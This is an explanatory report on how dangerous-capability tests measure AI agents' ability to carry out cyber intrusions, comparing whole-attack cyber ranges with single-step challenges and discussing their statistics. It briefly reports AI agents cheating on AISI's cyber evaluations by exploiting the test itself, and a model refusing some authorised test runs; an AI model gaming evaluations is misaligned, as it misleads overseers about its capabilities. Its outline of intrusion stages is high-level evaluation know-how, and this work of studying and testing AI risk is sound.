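# Measuring whole attack chains or single steps in dangerous-capability tests of AI

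## Harm pathways, their steps and the two kinds of test

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI system can do something that would help cause serious harm. AI developers and government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), run these tests on new models. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Much of this testing concerns computer intrusion and biological weapons, which both involve several steps. For example, a thief who wants a company's data has to get into its network, find the data, gain the permissions to reach it and then get it out. Failure at any of these steps can prevent the theft.

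Testers can therefore give the AI system the whole job and record whether it finishes, or split the job into steps and test each one separately. People cite both kinds of result as evidence of "cyber capability", although a high score on one does not guarantee a high score on the other.

A *harm pathway* is the ordered set of things that must succeed for a given harm to occur, including any alternative routes. A *step* is one separable action or achievement on the pathway, and a *stage* is a group of steps with one purpose.

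### Why the pathway comes before the test

Writing a pathway down is ordinary practice in safety engineering. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call this scenario building, which means laying out the causal steps that link a hazard (the source of the risk) to a harm. They pair it with risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to the scenario. When the scenario includes someone who intends the harm, the usual name is threat modelling. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) avoids that name because some AI risks have no clear attacker. It uses "risk pathway modeling" to show that the aim is to map the pathways, not to quantify the risk. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, similarly defines systemic risk modelling as a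 structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise.

Mapping the harm pathway before choosing tests matters because testers can easily end up measuring whatever is easy to test. Touzet and colleagues complain that attempts to quantify AI risk depend more on which measurements exist than on any causal account of the harm. They treat a capability score as an input to a risk model, not its output. Evaluators can infer little about risk from a model solving most of a set of security puzzles until someone has worked out which steps the puzzles represent and what else would have to go right for the harm to occur. Without a pathway, testers can also miss whole stages without noticing. In the Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that this has happened in cyber security,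 where evaluators have given much of their attention to the exploitation of software flaws and relatively little to reconnaissance, evasion and persistence.

A written pathway also shows how much of the harm a test covers. In Meta's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the threat scenarios describe "an essential part of the end-to-end pathway", and Meta tests whether a model uniquely enables that part. Testing only that part is reasonable if it really is essential, but an outsider can only check this against the full list of steps. The same review calls for Meta to describe the individual steps in each pathway more precisely.

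### The kill chain and ATT&CK

Cyber security had its pathways on paper long before anyone tested a language model. The best known is the intrusion kill chain, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, set out at the defence company Lockheed Martin. They adapted it from US military targeting doctrine. It has seven stages:

1. reconnaissance (choosing and researching a target)
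2. weaponization (preparing the malicious payload)
3. delivery (getting the payload to the target)
4. exploitation (triggering it)
5. installation (securing a lasting presence)
6. command and control (opening a channel back to the attacker)
7. actions on objectives (the theft or damage the attacker came for)

Hutchins and colleagues call the process a chain because "any one deficiency will interrupt the entire process". They were writing for defenders, who by this reasoning need to block only one stage to defeat an attempt. It also follows that an AI system being tested, or the person using it, has to get through all seven stages to succeed. But they describe attackers who try intrusion after intrusion and adjust each time, so defeating one attempt may not end the campaign.

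MITRE ATT&CK is a more detailed catalogue of what attackers do. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, started it in 2013 to document how real intruders behaved inside corporate networks. Its two main levels are tactics and techniques, which MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains as "why" and "how". A tactic is the attacker's goal at some moment, such as obtaining login credentials, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The part of the catalogue that covers company networks now has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Unlike the stages of the kill chain, the tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion may not involve all of them. An evaluator can use the kill chain to put the stages of an attack in sequence, and ATT&CK to find the many ways an attacker might get through each stage.

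### AND, OR and a five-step example

Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, uses a locked safe to show how to combine a sequence of steps with alternatives. The attacker's goal is at the top of a tree, and the branches below it show how to reach it. Branches joined by OR are alternatives. A burglar can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination, so opening the safe is possible if any one of these is. Branches joined by AND are all necessary. To overhear the combination, the burglar must listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the numbers aloud, so overhearing it is possible only if both steps are.

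The same tree can also show what an attack costs. An OR costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND costs the sum of its branches, so adding a necessary step never makes an attack cheaper and adding an alternative never makes it more expensive. Later refinements include the sequential AND, which matters for intrusions because it covers steps that must happen in a set order. *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (2022) includes it as a third kind of branch.

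In an invented example, an AI system tries to steal a body of data from a company network in five steps. The stage names are MITRE's, and the last column gives a *milestone* for each step, a checkable point on the pathway that marks progress.

| Step | Stage | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial access | The attacker can run commands on one machine inside the network |
| 2 | Discovery | The attacker knows which machine holds the data |
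| 3a | Privilege escalation | The attacker has higher permissions on the first machine |
| 3b | Credential access | The attacker holds another user's working login |
| 4 | Lateral movement | The attacker controls the machine that holds the data |
| 5 | Exfiltration | The data has arrived outside the network |

Suppose that either 3a or 3b is enough to make step 4 possible. The pathway is then:

1 AND 2 AND (3a OR 3b) AND 4 AND 5

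The steps form two routes, 1-2-3a-4-5 and 1-2-3b-4-5. An attacker who cannot escalate privileges (3a) can still succeed through credential access (3b). Both routes require lateral movement (4), so an attacker who cannot do that will fail. Step 4 may also be harder on one route than on the other, because privilege escalation gives the attacker more power over one machine, while credential access gives them somebody else's login.

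Real intrusions are messier than an attack tree suggests, because attackers double back. Schneier himself warns that there is always a chance that whoever draws the tree has forgotten an attack. Leaving out an alternative route makes the harm look harder to achieve than it is, while leaving out a necessary step makes it look easier.

### Testing a step and testing the whole

Most of the tests discussed here involve an *AI agent*, which is a language model connected to software, called a scaffold, that lets it act. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model generates its next step based on that output. In the tests that AISI described in May 2024, the scaffold gave models a Python interpreter, a command line and a way to edit files.

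Each agent run has a *token budget*, which caps the amount of text the model may read and write. It is counted in tokens, which are fragments of text about the size of a short word. AISI's 2024 agent tasks allowed 300,000 tokens for jobs that would take a human expert less than an hour, and 10 million for longer ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the budget for its simulated network attacks had reached 100 million by 2026. Any report of a result should state the budget, because an agent that ran out of tokens might have got further with more.

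A *step test* is a self-contained task that measures one step or skill from a starting point the tester chooses. In cyber security, the most common form is the *capture-the-flag challenge* (CTF), a puzzle also used in competitions for security enthusiasts. The tester hides a string of text, the flag, on a vulnerable system, and the agent has to find and exploit the weakness that leads to it. Grading is easy because the tester only has to check whether the agent returned the right string. A CTF may take several moves to solve, but it is normally built around one kind of problem.

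A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which an attacker must chain many steps to reach an objective. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, lists three features that distinguish a range from a CTF. First, a range closely resembles the systems the evaluator is worried about. Second, it measures effects other than finding a hidden string, such as whether the attacker changed how a piece of equipment behaves. Third, its network is complicated enough that the agent has to backtrack, or use something it learned in one part to get into another. The main result on a range is *end-to-end completion*, which means reaching the final objective in one run with no help between steps. Evaluators usually record milestones as well, so that an incomplete run still provides some information.

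The two types shade into each other. The evaluation company Irregular, in the working draft *CyScenarioBench*, puts a middle level between the single task and the full campaign, a test of one branch of an attack tree. But the contrast at the extremes is the one that causes trouble. **Passing five separate tests does not show that an agent can do the five in sequence, and failing the sequence does not show which step it lacks.**

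Testing the five steps above one at a time removes much of the work an agent must do in the full sequence. Each single-step test starts from a clean state and names the problem to solve. In the full sequence, the agent must decide for itself that discovery is finished and that it should now look for higher permissions, keep track of what it has found, and deal with any problems its earlier actions have caused. Irregular says that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they must order them or repair their own errors, though the draft gives no figures. It also concludes that task-only tests "underestimate operational risk". That seems backwards for the case it describes, because a model that passes the individual steps but fails the full sequence will look more dangerous on step tests than it is.

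If an agent stalls at step 3 of a five-step chain, it never attempts steps 4 and 5, so the run provides no data on them. The agent may be excellent at both. If evaluators record only that the agent failed, they can't tell whether it lacks one skill or all five. Milestones show where the run stopped, but not why, and they can't be used to grade steps the agent never reached.

### Why step tests came first

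Ghanem, who worked on AISI's cyber tests, gives mostly practical reasons why evaluators started with CTFs rather than ranges, despite those limits. In 2023 many evaluations were sets of questions with graded answers. AISI often had only a short time with a new model before its release, so it wanted tests that could be run and graded automatically, and CTFs suited this well. Public CTFs also came with a human baseline, because hundreds of competitors had already tried them. An obvious drawback is that players publish their solutions, which may end up in a model's training data.

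AISI's May 2024 tests show a compromise between measuring whole attack chains and measuring single steps. For cybersecurity, AISI used 83 public capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges for high-school students and 12 for university students, plus 10 that experts had written privately so that no solution could have leaked. For chemistry and biology, it was still using a set of more than 600 questions and was only beginning to develop tasks structured like CTFs.

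Ranges came later partly because they are hard to build. A typical CTF is a handful of lightweight containers, usually running Linux, on a flat network where every machine can see every other. It has few false trails and rarely anyone watching for intruders. Ghanem concedes that a designer could fix any one of these faults, but AISI chose to build from scratch, with full virtual machines, several operating systems, internal firewalls and clues that make sense across the whole network. He notes that people who can build ranges are scarce because most of them are busy defending real networks. The case for ranges also grew as models improved. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that CTFs may be approaching saturation, the point at which the best models solve so many that the scores no longer separate them.

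Even a range rarely covers a whole pathway. When Ghanem spoke in February 2025, AISI's ranges assumed that the attacker had already got in. The reasoning was that there are many ways to get in and that the interesting question is what happens next. In the five-step intrusion above, such a test would begin at step 2.

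## Cyber ranges: testing a whole attack

The attacker's starting point is one of several choices that a range's designers make before any model runs, and each choice affects what a result means. The designers first plan the network, deciding what their fictional organisation does, which machines and accounts it has, and which machines can reach which others. For its earlier ranges, AISI also planted a route, a series of weaknesses that each open the way to the next. A planted route guarantees that the range has a solution and gives the testers a list of steps to grade against. Designing, building and securing Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, took five months, according to The Jakarta Post.

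Next, the designers choose whether the attacker starts outside or inside the network, and what it starts with, such as a working login, a map of the network or just an address. The test doesn't measure whether the agent could have obtained these things itself. In the five-step data theft, an agent that starts with a second user's login doesn't need 3a or 3b.

The objective has to be something a program can check, such as control of a particular machine. Testers write this objective into the agent's instructions, set a token budget and sometimes a time limit, and let the agent work until it succeeds, gives up, or runs out of tokens or time.

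To credit intermediate steps, testers need evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own account of its progress. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) checks for marker files on each machine. When a task requires administrator powers, the marker has to be in a folder that only an administrator can open, which distinguishes full control of the machine from ordinary access.

Testers can then report the completion rate, which is the share of runs that reach the objective, and the average number of steps completed per run. These two measures can rank a pair of agents in opposite orders. On a 32-step range, an agent that finishes three runs in ten and completes no steps in the other seven averages 9.6 steps. An agent that stalls after step 30 every time averages 30 and never finishes. Only the first has carried out the attack, so the completion rate matters more for judging whether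 an agent can cause the harm unaided. The step count is most useful while no agent can finish, because only the step count can show any change until then.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The range that AISI calls The Last Ones simulates an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. The agent starts with access to the network, so the reconnaissance takes place inside it. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

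In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It did so in 3 of 10 runs, each limited to 100 million tokens, and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the range.

Mythos Preview's 22-step average combines three finished runs with seven that failed. The finished runs account for 96 of roughly 220 steps, which leaves about 18 steps for each failed run. Most of the model's six-step lead over Opus 4.6 therefore comes from three runs, and when it failed, it got only a little further on average than the older model did. The results look more like those of a model that usually stalls somewhere in the middle of the attack and sometimes gets all the way through. The two averages alone would suggest a model that is steadily better throughout.

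Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, focuses on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview did not complete the range in April. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the network, so its failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

Within a month, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. AISI concludes that capability can jump notably without a new model release. A range result applies only to the saved version tested, and it can go out of date within weeks even if the model's name stays the same.

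### How little ten runs settle

If an agent has the same chance of finishing a range on every run, AISI's April result of three finishes in ten makes 30% the best single estimate of that chance. But the result is also compatible with quite different chances. The exact 95% interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true chance were at the lower end, three *or more* finishes in ten would happen only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, three *or fewer* would happen only 2.5% of the time.

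| Range | Model | Runs finished | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The rise from three finishes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself that the newer checkpoint is better. If the two checkpoints were equally good and nine of their twenty runs succeeded, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur about 37% of the time. A score of zero also doesn't show that an agent can't finish a range, because an agent with no finishes in ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 31%. The newer checkpoint did better on both ranges, which makes a real improvement more likely than either result does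 alone.

These doubts concern how often an agent succeeds. Whether it can succeed at all is a different question, and one genuine finish answers it.

More runs would narrow the interval, but slowly. Estimating a 30% success rate to within about ten percentage points either way takes around 80 runs. Even then, the interval would reflect only chance variation between runs on that one network, not differences between networks. An agent that happens to be good at exploiting the particular weaknesses in The Last Ones could do much worse elsewhere. In May AISI had only two ranges, which it gave as its reason for leaving them out of its estimates of how long a cyber task models can complete. It based those estimates on a large collection of shorter tasks.

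### Why a failed run is hard to interpret

An agent that stops partway may simply have run out of tokens. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects it would have improved further with a larger budget. Some of the seven attempts that failed in April might therefore have succeeded with 200 million tokens.

Comparisons with older models are even less certain, because AISI did not give every model the same token budget. It stopped OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 10 million tokens. It ran Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex 15 times up to 10 million tokens and five times up to 100 million, so each model's results above 10 million tokens come from only five runs. AISI found that recent models gain more from a large budget than older ones do, so a small budget hides part of the difference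 between generations. In a later study of computing limits, AISI showed that raising the cap changes both the measured capability of agents and how fast frontier models appear to improve.

Testers can reduce the ambiguity by looking at when progress stopped. If an agent was still passing steps shortly before its tokens ran out, the budget is a likely cause. If it passed its last step early and spent the remaining tens of millions of tokens repeating itself without progress, a bigger budget would probably not have helped. Running the same agent again with twice the budget is a surer test.

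The agent software can also cause a run to fail. Over many hours, a poor scaffold may lose a login that the agent found early on. AISI acknowledges that the simple scaffold it uses for its shorter cyber tasks lowers success rates. Liu and colleagues ran four of their six models in an agent program from the model's own developer, such as OpenAI's Codex for GPT-5.5. They ran the other two, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1, in Anthropic's Claude Code because neither had such a program. A poor match between model and software could partly explain any low scores for those two.

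A model may also stop because it refuses to carry on. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in 12 of Liu and colleagues' runs inside their networks, and they left those runs out of its score. Counting refusals as failures would have made the model look less capable than it is, but leaving them out gives a fair score only if the refused runs would have gone about as well as the others.

### What the early ranges left out

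A finished run on The Last Ones shows less than the phrase "full network takeover" suggests. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once someone had given it network access. Each part of that description reflects something the range lacks.

The first missing element is initial access, and the second is anyone trying to stop the attack. AISI's two early ranges had no active defenders, lacked defensive tools that real networks often have, and did not penalize actions that would set off security alerts. An intruder in a monitored company may move slowly or leave a promising machine alone to avoid raising an alarm, but an agent on The Last Ones loses nothing by trying everything at once. Its completion rate therefore probably overstates how often it would succeed on the same network with a competent security team watching,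 and the range offers no way to work out by how much.

Another reason AISI changed its ranges was that it expected networks without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models. In April it announced work on hardened ranges, with active monitoring, software that looks for suspicious behaviour on each machine, and responses to incidents as they happen. By the end of the year it had a hardened range, but nobody was responding to incidents on it.

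### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a range with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no attack route planted by its designers. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies on another outlet's summary, adds that the NCSC's review found no complete route to the objective, so the designers didn't know whether the range had a solution when the first model started work.

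The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separately administered parts, for corporate work, systems management and research. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for the most powerful accounts, signed or encrypted internal traffic and protective software on the machines. The agent starts on an attack machine connected to the network, without a login. Its objective is to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part, which it proves by recovering a secret tied to the top administrator account. AISI gave the models only this objective, with no other guidance.

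OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that it completed, and an infrastructure fault unrelated to the attack cut short a twelfth, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, never solved it.

When every run succeeds, the lower end of the exact interval is easy to calculate. It is the chance *p* at which an unbroken series of successes would happen 2.5% of the time:

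p¹² = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.74

Twelve out of twelve is therefore compatible with a true success rate from about 74% to 100%. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 of 11, the interval starts at about 72%. It would start at about 62% if the interrupted run counted as a failure, so leaving that run out matters a little. The gap between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is very unlikely to be luck. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, and it were as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance that all three failures in their fifteen combined runs would be Sol's is 1 in 455.

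The result surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told *The Guardian*, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in tokens. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

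AISI had stopped its oldest models on The Last Ones at 10 million tokens. That limit would have cut off a typical successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra about a seventh of the way through. Eighty runs at the median price would cost about $13,000 in tokens, far less than the cost of five months of specialists' time. Running a range many times is now cheap compared with building a second one, but a second range would be needed to show whether the result holds on a different network.

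The models had no planted route to follow, so they had to work in a way that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Help Net Security, they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. Agents on Zero Energy could not rely on each stage having a way through, as they can on a range with a planted route, so a solution there is better evidence that an agent could cope with a network nobody designed as a puzzle.

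But the range still left out a good deal:

- It had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team and nobody, human or AI, to respond to an incident.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored logins, because it did not work well on the simulated machines.
- The software updates dated from before September 2026.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies have.

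The first three made the attack easier. The effect of the last is less clear. Real users make mistakes and forgotten systems often have old weaknesses, so a larger, messier network could give an attacker more ways in.

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", in a passage that The Jakarta Post quotes, because better agent software, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent might all improve on them. That is reasonable as a claim about what the models can do, but the findings don't set a minimum success rate against real companies, since a security team that notices the attack and cuts it off could push the rate well below these results. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, likewise said that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He nonetheless thought it possible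 and perhaps likely that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a more modest result for one of the same models. GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets, but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, yet GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. Both findings can be true, because the organisations tested different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Comparing such results requires a list of the defences on each target.

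### The stage that the models skipped

AISI had intended that an agent attacking Zero Energy would have to take over at least one of the company's outward-facing machines before it could reach the protected systems behind them. A misconfigured router removed this stage. The models could send traffic that appeared to come from inside the company, so they reached the protected internal services directly from their starting machine, though they still had no login. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the models had started "from a position of assumed compromise", which no one had intended. AISI's own checks had missed the error, according to Diario TI.

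The runs therefore show that the two Astra models can do a great deal once they can reach the inside of the network, but not whether they could have got that far without the router's mistake. They might have taken over the outer machines just as easily, but no one has tested this. In the next version, AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and test one starting position outside the network and one inside, so that it can measure each part.

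The shortcut was legitimate for an attacker, because real companies also misconfigure routers and a real intruder could exploit the mistake. It was a problem only for the evaluators, who were trying to say what they had measured.

Step counts are hard to interpret when an agent takes an unplanned route. Suppose a range has ten listed steps, and an agent finds its own way from step 2 straight to step 7 and then finishes the attack. If the testers credit only the steps they saw it take, it scores 6 out of 10, which is lower than the 8 scored by an agent that followed the planned route and stalled after step 8, even though only the first agent succeeded. If they credit every step up to the furthest point reached, the first agent scores 10, which exaggerates the range of skills it has shown because it skipped four of the steps. Whether an agent reached the objective doesn't depend on how the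 testers credit steps, so completion is the safer measure once agents start to leave the planned route.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checkers may undercount valid alternative routes. They met a similar problem in separate tests on web applications, where the checker counts a weakness only if its location matches a reference list. The agents sometimes found real weaknesses that were not on the list, including a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating content with AI. The researchers confirmed these finds by hand and reported them separately from the main score.

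Some unplanned routes do break the rules. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers can compare a suspicious run with the intended solution if the range has a planted route. Otherwise, someone has to go through the record of what the agent did to tell an ingenious attack from an exploit of the test itself.

### AgentCyberRange and CAIBench

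Researchers outside AISI have published ranges that others can download and run. Liu and colleagues, at Fudan University in China, released AgentCyberRange in June 2026. It has eight simulated company networks with a total of 156 machines. Only 43 of the machines lie on an attack route. The other 113 are decoys, which addresses the complaint that test networks contain too few false trails. Some machines restart periodically, so an agent has to secure a way back in or lose its progress. Other machines have antivirus software, and in selected ranges a second AI agent plays the defender and reacts to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. The Last Ones and Zero Energy have no such defender.

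Each agent starts with the address of an entry point and has up to 500 actions and two hours to take over as many machines as it can. GPT-5.5 met an average of 31.7% of the targets over three attempts, and the other five models averaged between 6% and 15%. On some networks, the leading agents took over nearly every machine, while on others they got no further than the entry point.

GPT-5.5's 31.7% on AgentCyberRange is close to its 30% on The Last Ones, but the two figures measure different things. AISI's 30% is the share of runs in which the model finished the whole attack. The 31.7% is the share of separate targets the model reached, which is closer to an average step count. On that sort of scale, Mythos Preview's 22 steps out of 32 in April would be 69%, although its completion rate was 30%.

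Liu and colleagues also report the share of targets that an agent met in at least one of its three attempts. For GPT-5.5 this was 43.9%, well above its average for a single attempt. The same agent could act very differently on the same network. In one attempt it attacked a vulnerable service with a ready-made tool and failed, and in another it wrote its own tool and got in. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can try again, provided the first attempt doesn't alert anyone.

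The two-hour limit may also partly explain low scores on AgentCyberRange. Runs by GLM-5.1 lasted 111 minutes on average, so many of them must have been at or near the limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution of Zero Energy took more than five hours, so all twelve of its successes would have been failures under a two-hour limit.

The hints are the most informative part of the design. In one version, the agent also receives a map of the network, and in another it receives the map and details of specific weaknesses. If an agent fails without the details and succeeds with them, its trouble was in finding the weakness. The map alone did little for several agents, because they still had to work out which machines mattered and how to get from one to the next. With the details, GPT-5.5's average rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. Finding weaknesses was therefore part of its difficulty, but it still failed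 to reach more than half of the targets when it knew where the weaknesses were.

In failed runs, agents seemed to have the same trouble connecting one stage to another. They spent a lot of effort on machines that had no weakness to exploit. In one network, the intended route was to take over a company wiki, find a login there for the company's code store, and use the code store to reach another machine. Agents took over the wiki but didn't search it properly, so they never found the login. An agent program built for penetration testing (authorised attacks that companies commission) failed at the same point. A single-step test that included the login would not have revealed this problem.

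Agents also struggled to avoid detection. They could alter an attack to get past antivirus software, but they repeatedly set off decoy services and left warnings in the logs. AISI's early ranges would not have penalized them for this.

The security company Alias Robotics published CAIBench, a collection of cyber security tests that includes ranges, in October 2025. Its approach to ranges is broader than AISI's because it also measures defence. Alias Robotics' *cyber ranges* documentation lists scores for threats blocked, weaknesses repaired, incident response time and whether the organisation's services stayed running. The service score matters because a defender could stop most attacks by switching everything off.

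AISI's ranges leave open how much an active defender changes an attacker's chances. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55% when the company's automated defender changed the network's rules during the attack. The company is describing its own product, so the claim needs independent confirmation. Even if the claim is accurate, attackers still succeeded more than half the time in at least one set-up.

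## Single-step tests and how well they predict whole attacks

A range takes months to build, and its main result usually comes from about ten runs of one attack on one network. Each step test covers much less of an attack, but evaluators can build dozens of them and run each one repeatedly.

### How AISI's narrow suite works

To build a step test, the tester picks one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website, and sets up a small system with a weakness that calls for that skill. The tester also supplies whatever a real attacker would have needed to obtain earlier, such as a connection to the system or a copy of a program to study. Someone must then check that the task can be solved. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) includes a solution script for every task, and automatic checks rerun the scripts to catch tasks that have stopped working.

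AISI calls its collection of such tasks the narrow suite. Its 96 tasks test skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes the 70 tasks that it uses for comparisons over time. Of these, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices with one to three years in the field, 19 suit practitioners with three to ten years, and eight suit experts with more than ten. Each model gets five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

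That makes 350 attempts per model. If they were all independent, a score of 50% would be accurate to within about five percentage points, a far narrower margin than ten range runs give. But five attempts at the same puzzle tend to succeed or fail together, so the true margin is wider, at worst about 12 points, which is what 70 independent attempts would give. The margin is also much wider within a single difficulty level, since each has fewer tasks. The expert level, for example, has only eight.

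Single-step tasks save evaluators less on tokens than their small size might suggest. On tasks that it solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost AISI $15.17 per task, while a 100-million-token range run cost about $85. At those prices, 70 tasks cost about $1,060 and ten range runs about $850. Evaluators save mainly on construction, because they don't have to design a whole company network. The 70 tasks also test 70 different problems instead of one.

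Single-step tests also make failures easier to interpret. If an agent passes the cryptography tasks but fails the web tasks, it has trouble with web exploitation. When an agent stalls halfway through a cyber range, it is harder to tell whether it lacked a skill, a plan or enough tokens.

AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the narrow tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. From these times it calculated a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in human time) that the model completes with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

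The strongest argument for step tests is that they can measure progress before any agent can finish a whole attack. According to AISI, models could complete only apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and began to complete expert-level ones in 2025. No model finished an AISI range until April 2026, so completion rates on the ranges would have shown none of that improvement.

The narrow suite has since lost much of this value for the most capable models. Only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more. In May 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. The longest task takes 12 hours, so the suite can't show at what length these models start to fail. The 2.5-million-token limit now serves partly to keep the measurement possible, because without it success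 rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon at all.

### Scoring the steps inside a larger task

Other test designers keep the steps inside one task so they can see both how far an agent got and whether it finished. The early examples tested models that are now well out of date, but their designs remain useful.

Zhang and colleagues took 40 puzzles from four professional-level CTF competitions. They measured difficulty by the time the fastest human team had needed, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. They broke puzzles into *subtasks*, a series of questions ending with "What is the flag?" An agent can attempt the puzzle unguided, knowing only the goal, or work through the questions in order, with one answer allowed for each.

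OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 46.8% on the subtasks, the highest of eight models, but finished only 10% of the puzzles unguided. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 43.9% and finished 17.5%. That is four puzzles against seven, with one attempt at each, so it is weak evidence that Claude was better. Both models had a much larger gap between their subtask scores and their completion rates.

Part of that gap arises because the questions themselves give the agent hints. In the worked example, GPT-4o fails to identify the file that contains a flaw, and the next question names the file. The guided agents also had up to five moves per subtask, compared with 15 for a whole unguided puzzle. Even so, neither model reached the flag more often with guidance. o1-preview stayed at 10%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 15%. The models evidently found it much easier to answer the intermediate questions than to use the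 answers to reach the flag.

*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) avoids giving the agent hints by grading its log afterwards. It divides each of its 33 tasks into command milestones, such as identifying a service on the target, and groups these into stages such as discovery and exploitation. A language model checks the log against each milestone, and a person can correct its mistakes. The *progress rate* is the share of command milestones the agent reached. The milestones come from known solutions, but the researchers worded them broadly so that an agent could reach them with different tools.

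Their agent captured the flag in 21% of tasks alone and in 64% with a person's help. On the 11 tasks built around publicly known flaws, that help raised its successes from one to eight. This large gain suggests that the agent could perform many of the actions these attacks needed but had trouble organising them. The comparison can't confirm this, because the person may also have contributed security knowledge that the agent lacked.

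*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) uses eleven milestones, some in sequence and others on parallel paths, and people judge which ones the agent reached. Its 120 targets exclude CTF-style puzzles, because published solutions have probably entered the models' training data. Such exposure can make a model look much more capable than it is. Zhang and colleagues cite an example from another set of puzzles, in which a version of Claude 3 beat the median human score on a 2022 final but scored nothing on the 2023 final, which came after its training data ended.

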